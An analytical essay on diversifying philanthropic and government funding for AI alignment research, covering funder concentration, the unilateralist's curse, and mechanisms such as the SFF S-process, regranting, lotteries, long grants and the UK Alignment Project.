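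In July 2026, an adviser to wealthy donors said a second organisation the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than Coefficient Giving doubling in size. In the adviser's view, funding is too concentrated when nobody could replace a grantee's main funder if it left. The adviser had sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. A scandal or a loss of assets at a dominant funder would also hurt all its grantees at once. Staff who assess $100 million grants are also rarely well suited to assessing $100,000 ones, which need faster decisions and lighter checks.

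The adviser also doubted that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year. Coefficient Giving was on course to roughly double its grantmaking in 2026, but money from Anthropic's listing could grow faster than that. Donations would then sit unspent while the organisation hired more staff.

The adviser conceded that new funders might poach experienced staff from existing ones, make worse grants at first, duplicate overheads and unknowingly pay for the same project twice. The adviser also disclosed a conflict of interest, since an advisory business and a small global health fund would gain if donors took the advice. Much of the argument concerned global health, where grantmakers can compare programmes more easily than in alignment.

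For research bets, the most important objection is that a second funder may hire people with the same views as the first. Suppose a good but unusual proposal has a 40% chance of convincing any one funder. With two independent funders, it has a 64% chance of convincing at least one. If the two always agree on half of all proposals because their staff have similar backgrounds, and judge the rest independently, the chance falls to 52%, which halves the benefit of adding the second funder.

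Two funders can also depend on the same money. Coefficient Giving has long relied on GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to choose many of its global health grants. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* argues that the two organisations are not independent and that a single volatile source of wealth now affects both.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) calls for other donors and estimates that the opportunities it recommends to them are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It gives no calculation, and much of the difference seems to come from grants that Good Ventures does not want to make or is badly placed to make. For example, a conservative policy group may have more influence if its donors are conservative. Many leading grantees also want less than half of their money to come from one source,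 so another donor's dollar can allow them to accept a dollar from Good Ventures.

These reasons apply more to policy than to research. For research, a more relevant reason is that a second funder's judgement has already helped in one case. Coefficient Giving has admitted that it was slow to recognise that advances in AI were making technical safety work more valuable, and it was glad that a smaller multi-donor fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been making grants in the area.

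### The unilateralist's curse

Having more funders also makes it more likely that one of them will pay for a harmful project. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) covers cases where any one of several well-meaning people can start a project alone. Some overestimate the project's value and others underestimate it, but the most optimistic person decides whether it happens. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 and wrongly expected them to do little harm.

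In their model, each funder's estimate is the project's true value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Any one funder has a 16% chance of judging a harmful project with a value of −1 to be worthwhile. The table applies the model to this project and to a good one with a value of +1.

| Large funders | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
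| One | 16% | 84% |
| Two | 29% | 97% |
| Four | 50% | 99.9% |
| Fifteen | 93% | Almost 100% |
| Four, if two must approve | 12% | 99% |
| Four, each acting only on an estimate above 1 | 9% | 94% |

A second funder adds 13 percentage points to both the good and the harmful project's chance of being funded, so two funders do better than one if good projects are more common than equally harmful ones. A third adds 11 points to the harmful project's chance but only 2 to the good one's, so it helps only if good projects are more than five times as common. The adviser expected fewer than fifteen large funders, but without precautions that would still be enough for almost every such harmful project to find a backer.

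In this model, four funders who require a second approval make fewer harmful grants than a single funder does and miss fewer good projects. Funders can also take precautions without talking to each other. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that each of four funders should act only if its own estimate of a project's value is above about 1. All these results assume that funders' errors are independent, so a second approval helps less if both funders have the same blind spot.

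One remedy in the original paper is for a group to hand authority to one of its members, so the adviser was not quite right to argue that none of the remedies gives power to a single decision-maker. Bostrom and colleagues do see drawbacks in their own example of this remedy, a rule that the tallest person decides.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that the original paper on the curse concedes that history does not clearly support its advice to hold back. People may also be less naive than the model assumes. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse is weaker when people learn from others' decisions not to act. For example, a funder who knows that three others have rejected a proposal can take that as a warning.

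When an unusual alignment project fails, it usually wastes money but does little other harm. The unilateralist's curse is a bigger concern for work that could make AI systems more dangerous, such as a training method that improves capabilities more than safety, so it makes sense to require a second approval for those projects. Extending that requirement to every odd theory would make it harder to fund unfamiliar ideas, which reviewers already find hard to judge.

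The reverse problem arises when a project needs several funders, for example because the grantee wants several large donors or because one funder pays only if others contribute. If all four funders have to agree, the good project in the table goes ahead only half the time.

### Six ways to pay for variety

Funding more people does not necessarily diversify their assumptions. The table shows what each method changes directly and, separately, how it affects the range of assumptions.

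| Method | What it changes | Does it diversify assumptions? |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved budget | What unusual proposals compete against | Yes, if the reserve is for work that avoids a named assumption |
| S-process | How much one enthusiastic evaluator can do | Only if evaluators disagree about assumptions |
| Regranting | Who makes small grants | Only if regrantors disagree about assumptions |
| Lottery | Who wins among sound proposals | Only as far as the pool is varied |
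| Long grants to people | How freely researchers can change direction | Perhaps, but the funder cannot steer it |
| Public call | Who applies | Partly, by attracting other disciplines |

#### Reserved budgets and the S-process

A reserved budget lets a theory proposal compete against other unusual proposals instead of having to outrank a test suite that could be ready in six months. The definition of the reserve matters because a fund for "high-risk research" could spend everything on risky interpretability, while a fund for agendas that would still work if future systems were unlike language models would have to support other work. *Opportunity seeds*, from the British research agency ARIA, is an example of a reserve based on size. ARIA lists these small grants separately from large programmes such as Safeguarded AI, but a small project can easily share a large one's assumptions.

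Money reserved for one kind of work can also end up funding another. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a main track with six evaluators and two specialised tracks, for fairness and freedom, with three each. The fund expected evaluators to recommend $2–4 million in each specialised track, but they recommended $1.8 million for fairness and $14 million for freedom. Applications that had asked to be considered under freedom received less than $12 million from all the tracks together, so at least $2 million from the freedom track went to applications that had not. The fund concluded that evaluators had crossed the boundaries so much that the tracks meant less than planned.

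Within each track, the fund uses its S-process, which is short for "simulation process":

1. Each recommender states how valuable the first dollar to each applicant would be and how quickly the value of further dollars falls.
2. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their figures.
3. The funder, Jaan Tallinn, decides how far to defer to each recommender.
4. Software divides the money. In an earlier round, simulated recommenders took turns giving $1,000 to whatever they valued most until the money ran out.
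5. Tallinn can make final adjustments.

Suppose three recommenders control $100,000 each. Two of them score a mainstream project at 6 and a theory project at 1, while the third scores the mainstream project at 4 and the theory project at 9. A committee that used average scores would fund only the mainstream project, which averages 5.3 against the theory project's 3.7. In the S-process, the third recommender can give their $100,000 to the theory project.

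Some grants in the 2025 results depended almost entirely on one group of recommenders. PIBBSS, which studies intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems, was recommended for about $1 million, of which the main track contributed only $12,000 and the freedom track nearly all the rest. MIRI's recommendation included $46,000 from the main track and $1.56 million from the freedom track, but this difference may be weak evidence of what the main-track recommenders thought of its work. Two of the six, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, and the rules of an earlier round barred recommenders from funding organisations where they had a conflict of interest.

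A recommender from that earlier round, which distributed $9.6 million, thought that no recommender alone would have spent the whole budget, and that the group came close only by combining everyone's favourites. This suggests that several recommenders together find projects that one would miss. But more than half of the money went to organisations with explicit effective altruist branding, even though the fund has no formal link to the movement. If recommenders share a background, their favourites will often share assumptions too.

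In 2025, the fund offered $9.7 million of its $34 million as matching pledges, which it pays only if other donors contribute. These pledges make a grantee less dependent on Tallinn, but a very unpopular agenda might not attract other donors. Nearly all of PIBBSS's recommendation was a matching pledge, so one track's enthusiasm did not guarantee it the money.

#### Regranting

A regranting programme gives several people their own budgets to grant without committee approval. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has about 40 such people, called speculators, with a combined budget of roughly $20 million. Applicants need a grant from a speculator to be sure of consideration in the S-process, the fund's main round, so speculators also influence who reaches it.

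If each of 40 regrantors has an independent 10% chance of liking an unusual proposal, the chance that at least one does is 98.5%. If they think so alike that they are equivalent to five independent people, the chance falls to 41%. Choosing regrantors who think differently is therefore more important than having many.

The fund raises or lowers each speculator's budget according to how their grants turn out. This rewards good judgement if the fund can recognise good outcomes. But if it relies on what later evaluators think, speculators will have a reason to fund what they expect those evaluators to like, and their grants will become less varied over time.

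#### Lotteries among sound proposals

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject weak proposals and draw winners from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has allocated its Explorer Grants this way since 2013.

Suppose 100 alignment proposals pass the filter, ten of them avoid the common assumption, and there is money for 20. If reviewers rank the ten just below the best mainstream work, an ordinary competition will fund none of them. A lottery will fund two on average, and at least one about 90% of the time. But if only one such proposal passes the filter, the lottery gives it only a 20% chance of funding.

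A lottery also discards what reviewers know about the differences between sound proposals. The loss is small if they can hardly tell a 1% chance of success from a 5% one, but large if a few proposals are clearly much better. A funder could combine a lottery with a reserved budget by holding separate draws for work that relies on the common assumption and work that doesn't.

#### Long grants to people

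This method has the best evidence, though it comes from biomedical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The NIH typically paid for a specific project for three years and was strict about renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder, appointed people for about five years, let them change direction and was lenient at the first review. Scientists who lost their appointment received two more years of funding while they looked for another source.

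In 1980, Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third anyway, though he expected to lose his funding if it failed within the grant period. The work later won him a share of a Nobel Prize.

For a fairer test, Azoulay and colleagues compared HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with scientists in similar fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of HHMI investigators. After leaving out people with no good match, they had 69 investigators and 348 others. The HHMI scientists

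- published 39% more papers, and nearly twice as many in the most-cited 1%
- published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment
- used newer terms and moved further from their own earlier topics.

You would expect more failures if scientists were taking more risks, and the rise in failures makes it less likely that HHMI simply picked people who were about to do well. But HHMI did not choose scientists at random, and its panels may have recognised people who were already planning to branch out. HHMI scientists also had larger research budgets, and they did not publish more papers per dollar.

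The HHMI scientists' output began to pull ahead only four or five years after their appointment, which may be too late for alignment if powerful AI systems arrive soon. Researchers who are free to choose their topics can also still all choose the same fashionable one, so long grants are most likely to diversify assumptions if the funder first selects people who disagree with each other.

#### The UK Alignment Project

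A public call can reach people a funder's staff would never have met. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the Alignment Project attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields including economics, cognitive science and learning theory.

Besides LawZero's Scientist AI, the institute describes two projects in some detail. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere will study how rules, incentives and deliberate forgetting could keep AI systems in check. Two Stanford researchers will test a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce. These projects differ in their assumptions about future AI as well as in who receives the money. The economists' work might apply to systems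 very unlike today's, while the training method depends on developers continuing to train models in a broadly similar way.

The scope of the call also helped, because it did not favour a particular method. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* asks how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and how to design systems that do not try. But the institute judged applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. None of these criteria measures whether a proposal would still work if the others failed, so sixty proposals could each score well and still share an assumption. About 94% of the rejections came at the first stage, so any bias in that quick assessment would have had a large effect.

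The backers all paid into one selection process, so the judgement behind the grants is less varied than the backers are. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the £27 million. It says its money did not influence the selection and only allowed the fund to support more of the projects that had already passed review. This arrangement lets a lab pay for research it might not have chosen itself, and does so better than a larger internal safety team or a lab-run grant programme would.

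The UK government originally planned a second funding round, but one is unlikely this year. Without it, an economist who has just started working on alignment may have to apply to the same few philanthropic funders as everyone else or go back to economics.
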